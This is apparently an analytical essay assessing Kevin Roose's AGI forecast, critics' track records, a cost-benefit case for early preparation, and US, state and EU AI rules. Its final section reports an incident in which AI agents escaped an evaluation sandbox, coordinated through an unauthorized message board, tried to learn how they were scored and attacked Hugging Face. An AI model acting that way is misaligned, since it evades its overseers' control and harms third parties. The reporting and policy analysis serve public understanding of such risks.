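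Ed Zitron, who writes a popular newsletter and runs a public relations firm, fits the description better. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu finds that Zitron's forecasts that had come due were generally wrong, and so was the reasoning behind them. In 2024 Zitron argued that, for fundamental reasons, language models could not improve further. He also said that Google's goal of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company's chief executive should be fired, but Gemini reached 750 million. In January 2026 he was still saying that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago".

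Luu's method has weaknesses, most of which he admits. He asked ChatGPT for a list of predictions, read the posts it linked to, and dropped any predictions he judged impossible to test or trivially true. The selection therefore depended on his own judgment, and he plainly can't stand Zitron's writing. Even so, he left out a widely mocked prediction about OpenAI's collapse, because Zitron had actually written that the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?* accepts Luu's findings and criticizes the press for still using Zitron as its AI skeptic when more careful ones are available.

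Marcus is one of those, and his record is mixed. He has conceded that he did not foresee how well OpenAI's Deep Research, which writes reports from web searches, might work, but he maintains that most of his 2022 warnings held up. He made a good point that reasoning models suited math and code, but it gave little hint of how far they would go there. He hasn't changed his general view. In June 2026 he said that the race for computing power would eventually hit a wall (Ma, 2026, *Hyperscalers could end up resembling airlines*).

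A different objection is that none of this amounts to intelligence. Defector's *Toward A Theory Of Kevin Roose* responds to a post in which Roose said that nobody can be a serious critic of AI while denying that it is useful. It argues that hardly anyone denies AI's usefulness, and that Roose was using this modest point to put much bigger claims beyond dispute. Defector's *Only Kevin Roose’s Editors Despise Him More Than I Do* adds that intelligence is "not an emergent property of being sufficiently good at math". That is a fair caution against reading too much into the Riemann hypothesis, and Roose did sometimes move quickly from one claim to the other. But his forecast doesn't depend on whether AI is intelligent, because a system that did nearly all cognitive tasks would meet his definition of AGI even if it understood no more than a calculator does. Defector also doesn't say what intelligence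 is, so no result could count for or against its view.

Mounk's *The Peculiar Persistence of the AI Denialists* counts three claims as denial: that AI is incompetent, that it isn't truly intelligent, and that people overstate its economic effect. It is now plainly false that AI is generally incompetent, and Roose was right about the people who said so. Whether AI is intelligent depends mostly on what one means by the word. Doubts about the economic effect are reasonable on the available figures, and calling them denial makes it harder to learn why so much extra code has produced so little extra software.

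### How much of "almost all" the evidence covers

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". "Jagged" means that a system can be far better than people at one task and worse than a competent employee at the next, which describes the results of 2026 well. The evidence for Roose's "almost all cognitive tasks" is very strong where a proof checker or a set of tests can confirm the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. It is moderate for desk work that takes a few hours and is then reviewed by a person. It is weak for work that depends on choosing the right problem or noticing that a finished piece isn't good enough, where direct tests mostly show AI falling short. Neither the benchmarks nor Epoch's tasks provide much evidence either way about teaching a class, running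 a department or negotiating a contract, and such jobs make up a large share of paid cognitive work.

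## The case for preparing early, and what governments have done

Roose meant his third argument to persuade even readers who rejected the other two, since much of the preparation would be worthwhile even if AGI came in 2036. Reaching the end of 2027 without AGI would not refute it. Whether the argument is sound depends on what the preparation is and what it costs.

### When early preparation pays

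A measure that helps only if AGI arrives early is worth its cost when

*p* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability that AGI arrives early, *L* is the loss that the measure would avert in that case, and *C* is the cost of the measure. Many measures also do some good whenever AGI arrives, or if it never does. If *B* stands for that benefit, the condition becomes

*B* + *p* × *L* > *C*

When *B* alone is greater than *C*, the measure is worth having even if *p* is zero. This is a no-regret measure.

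Suppose a government is considering two programs (all the numbers are invented). One strengthens the cyber defenses of hospitals and power companies. It costs $10 billion, prevents $12 billion of damage by ordinary criminals and foreign spies, and would prevent another $40 billion if AGI arrived by the end of 2027. Its expected net benefit is $2 billion even if there is no chance of AGI by then, and $6 billion if the chance is 10%.

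The other program spends $60 billion retraining office workers for jobs that AGI could not do. It would avert $200 billion in lost income if AGI arrived by the end of 2027, but would achieve almost nothing if AGI arrived in 2036, because many of those workers would have retired and the list of safe jobs would be out of date. The program breaks even when *p* is 30%. It is worth its cost at 50%, when it averts an expected $100 billion, but not at 10%, when the expected figure is $20 billion.

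Roose's "even if" argument holds for cyber defense but not for the retraining program. If we assume AGI will come in 2036, *p* is zero and the $60 billion is wasted, so the case for spending that much now depends on a defensible forecast of when AGI will arrive.

The government could prepare for the expensive case more cheaply by spending $2 billion now on designing the retraining program and tracking which jobs AI is taking, then paying the $60 billion only if AGI looks close. Starting late would help fewer people, so suppose it averts $160 billion instead of $200 billion. The gain if AGI comes early is then $100 billion, and the $2 billion is worth spending if *p* is above 2%. Few people would put the chance of early AGI below that. The plan also depends on officials recognizing the signs in time, which they might not.

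Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* applies similar reasoning to AI research done by AI systems. It proposes deciding in advance at what point such research becomes dangerous and, if companies pass that point, giving them incentives to move resources from the riskiest work to safer work. Slowing research would be expensive, but it could not be carried out at all without these thresholds, and writing them takes little effort.

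*L* is only the part of the loss that a measure would prevent, so it is easy to misuse the formula by making *L* too large. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. If *L* included that whole loss, almost any measure could look worthwhile. For many proposals, nobody knows how much of the loss they would prevent. David Krueger, who helped set up the British government's institute for studying AI risks, has since called many of the methods "silly" and "BS", according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. Marsh, in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, finds that some proposals look great at first but fail once one traces their effects through a detailed scenario.

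*L* can even be negative. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that a policy against one AI disaster may make another more likely, especially where controlling AI conflicts with distributing it widely. For example, letting only a few approved companies run the strongest models might make it harder for terrorists to use them, but would give those companies a great deal of power.

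Cyber defense is probably a no-regret measure in reality as well as in the example. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University write that Chinese operatives have already infiltrated the American power grid, and that only 10–20% of the electricity system is under federal cybersecurity oversight. Those are reasons to spend money on protecting the grid whatever happens to AI. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) called for the same kind of hardening across critical parts of the economy, along with civil defense against crippling cyberattacks. Beall (2025), in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, thought there might be only three years left and was willing to consider nationalization if necessary. Unlike the case for cyber defense, the case for nationalization depends almost entirely on when AGI arrives.

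### Objections to planning around AGI

Critics of Roose's position mostly accept that power grids need protecting, but they object to making AGI the reason for policy. The AI Now Institute argues that the supposed race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI systems that already affect people. It cites Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who played down data centers' harm to the climate by saying that people were not going to organize to solve climate change anyway. On that view, the data centers should come first because AGI offers the best chance of a solution.

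Salvaggio calls this "generality debt." People put off decisions, hoping that a future general system will make them easier, and the problems pile up if it never comes. He also complains that labor unions have had little say in discussions of AGI, although its builders mostly agree that they want to transform labor. Max Read told CJR that bosses and investors were excited about AI because they kept hearing it would cut labor costs. If he is right, predicting that AGI will replace workers may encourage employers to try replacing them before the technology is good enough.

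The most damaging example is the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk, which began dismissing US federal staff and closing programs in early 2025. In *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?*, the political scientist Henry Farrell recalls telling someone close to the project that destroying the government's capacity to make decisions would harm the country. He paraphrases the answer as "so what? We’ll have AGI by late 2026." *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, published in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, cautions that speculation about AI was only one of the justifications for the cuts. But late 2026 has come, no leading company has formally declared AGI, and a government that had counted on it would now be short of the people it needs to prepare.

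Governments could also write rules too early. A rule that suits today's models may not suit the next ones, and the companies and agencies that have adapted to it will resist changing it. Laws that identify dangerous models by the computing power used in training have this weakness, because a more efficient training method could produce an equally capable model below the threshold. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he preferred targeted, technical measures with large benefits and small drawbacks. For biological weapons, for instance, he wanted several imperfect checks that together would stop most people, because no single safeguard would stop everyone.

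Another, simpler complaint was that nobody had explained what preparing meant. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* raised it in response to Ezra Klein's interview with Ben Buchanan, and Klein himself had admitted the same thing.

### The replies

Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, give the best answer to the charge that talk of AGI serves the companies. They point out that the companies are trying to build AGI whether or not anyone else discusses it, and expect to succeed in two to five years. If the public doesn't shape that project now, it may not get another chance. Lazar and Pascal even ask whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. People can therefore take the forecast seriously in order to oppose the companies. The argument depends only loosely on a date, since public debate requires few resources and a modest chance of AGI within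 a few years justifies it.

The reply to the complaint about vagueness came later. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought about 80 officials and experts to the US Capitol to discuss what the government could do without agreeing on a timeline. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) lists the resulting options:

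- definitions of advanced AI based on what it can do, such as automating research, with warning signs to watch for
- government staff able to test models independently
- war games and contingency plans for misuse or loss of control
- secure channels for AI companies to report incidents
- a coordination center modeled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center
- closer work with allies, especially those that supply AI hardware

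The participants called such steps "no-regrets" because they do not require a confident prediction, which is a looser standard than the formula's. A new coordination center for advanced AI would have little to do if AI stopped improving, so it is better described as cheap insurance. Better incident reporting and plans for AI-assisted cyberattacks are closer to no-regrets measures, because such attacks are already happening. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, co-hosted the event and funded the report, so the participants' agreement is weak evidence of wider opinion.

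These proposals also address part of the AI Now Institute's objection, because independent testing and incident reporting would help against the harms of current systems as well as those of AGI. But legislators have limited time, and war games would take some of it away from problems such as landlords using faulty software to screen tenants. That lost time should be counted in *C*, but advocates of preparation rarely include it.

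### What existed in March 2025

Roose wrote that he saw no realistic plan at any level of government, though governments had taken some steps by then. The EU had passed its AI Act, which began banning practices such as social scoring in February 2025. Britain and the United States had institutes that tested advanced models, and leading companies had made voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. But on his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked a 2023 order by Joe Biden that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

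Roose was right that none of this amounted to a plan for systems that could do most cognitive work. Ten months after the column, the Federation of American Scientists found that the US government had no robust contingency plans for future AI systems that posed risks to society as a whole. Its participants thought that federal efforts were fragmented and aimed mainly at existing AI.

### What governments have added since

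The Trump administration has mostly tried to speed AI up. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported faster construction of data centers and some government testing of models. An executive order on AI innovation and security does more for preparedness. According to an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, the order directs the federal cybersecurity agency to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get advanced AI tools to defend their systems. This closely resembles the no-regret measure in the example above, though a power company would also need staff who can run the tools.

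The administration has refused to slow development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that "we can't pause" because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters." The AI Now Institute had warned that belief in AGI would lead to this kind of reasoning.

States and the EU have passed the binding rules. The trade publication The Paypers summarized the state laws in November 2026, and the law firm Morrison Foerster described the Illinois audits in July.

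| Law | Main requirements | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days; whistleblowers get legal protection | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
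| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar rules, plus yearly independent audits of large developers | From the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models document them, and those with the most powerful models also assess and reduce serious risks; stricter rules cover high-risk uses | Model rules since August 2025; in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 |

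The California law makes companies explain how they manage catastrophic risks, but it lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the minimum revenue that brings a company under the law. The Illinois audits are a stronger check because an outsider will examine whether a company does what it promised. The industry has resisted such audits elsewhere. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat audit requirements in states including Massachusetts while its own chief scientist was warning against racing ahead.

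International agreements are even weaker. On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Developers also promise to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which lets them decline it. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA criticised the declaration as too weak, and notes that it contains no shared limits on risk.

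Stanciuc counts six countries that signed the declaration, while the Dutch government lists nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The declaration remains open to new signatories, according to Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), so later signings probably explain the difference.

Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI risks within a year, Al Jazeera reported. So far this is only a request. If countries met his deadline, they would finish about a month before the period covered by Roose's forecast ends.

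### Job loss

The largest gap is in employment, where a system matching Roose's definition of AGI would have its most obvious effect. The three state laws deal with catastrophic harms and do nothing for people who lose their jobs. The EU AI Act treats software for hiring and dismissing workers as high-risk, which protects people from unfair automated decisions but not from being replaced by a machine. Neither the Paris Call nor the Federation of American Scientists' list of options mentions employment.

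The 2025 AI Action Plan comes closest to a federal policy. It proposed a research hub at the Department of Labor to study AI's effects on jobs, and some retraining money from existing funds. Otherwise, Americans who lose work to AI can claim ordinary unemployment insurance, which lasts up to 26 weeks in most states. That suits someone between jobs but would be little help if a whole occupation disappeared. Ball, who is not enthusiastic about heavy regulation, told Wiblin that AI might greatly reduce the human role in the economy even as output soared.

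Governments have some excuse for not spending heavily to prepare for AGI, since the case for large retraining programs depends on when it is expected to arrive. They have less excuse for not having plans, because planning costs little and can be worthwhile even for an unlikely event.

### The Hugging Face breach

These arrangements faced an early test in July 2026, when AI agents escaped the environment where OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills and then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated through an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and, Axios reports, paused parts of its work on new models.

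Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force, and it may not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury, which a break-in at a software platform is unlikely to do. A model's deception can also count if it evades the developer's controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. But the law exempts deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, and lawyers could argue about whether a hacking test qualifies. Even when a company must report an incident, the report goes to the state's emergency services office and stays confidential.

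OpenAI also had no formal policy of its own for telling the public about serious incidents. "Right now we don't have one, and that's the big issue," Ball told Axios in September, adding that other companies didn't either. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had recommended the previous November that AI companies help the federal cybersecurity agency update its plans for responding to incidents. Those updates would have helped prepare for an attack like this one.

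The breach strengthens the case for no-regret measures, because many defenses against human hackers also work against AI agents, and Hugging Face would have needed them anyway. It also shows the limits of relying on victims to defend themselves when a developer can lose control of hundreds of agents at once. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. One week earlier, OpenAI and Hugging Face had both signed the Paris Call, which includes a promise of shutdown mechanisms for models in internal use.
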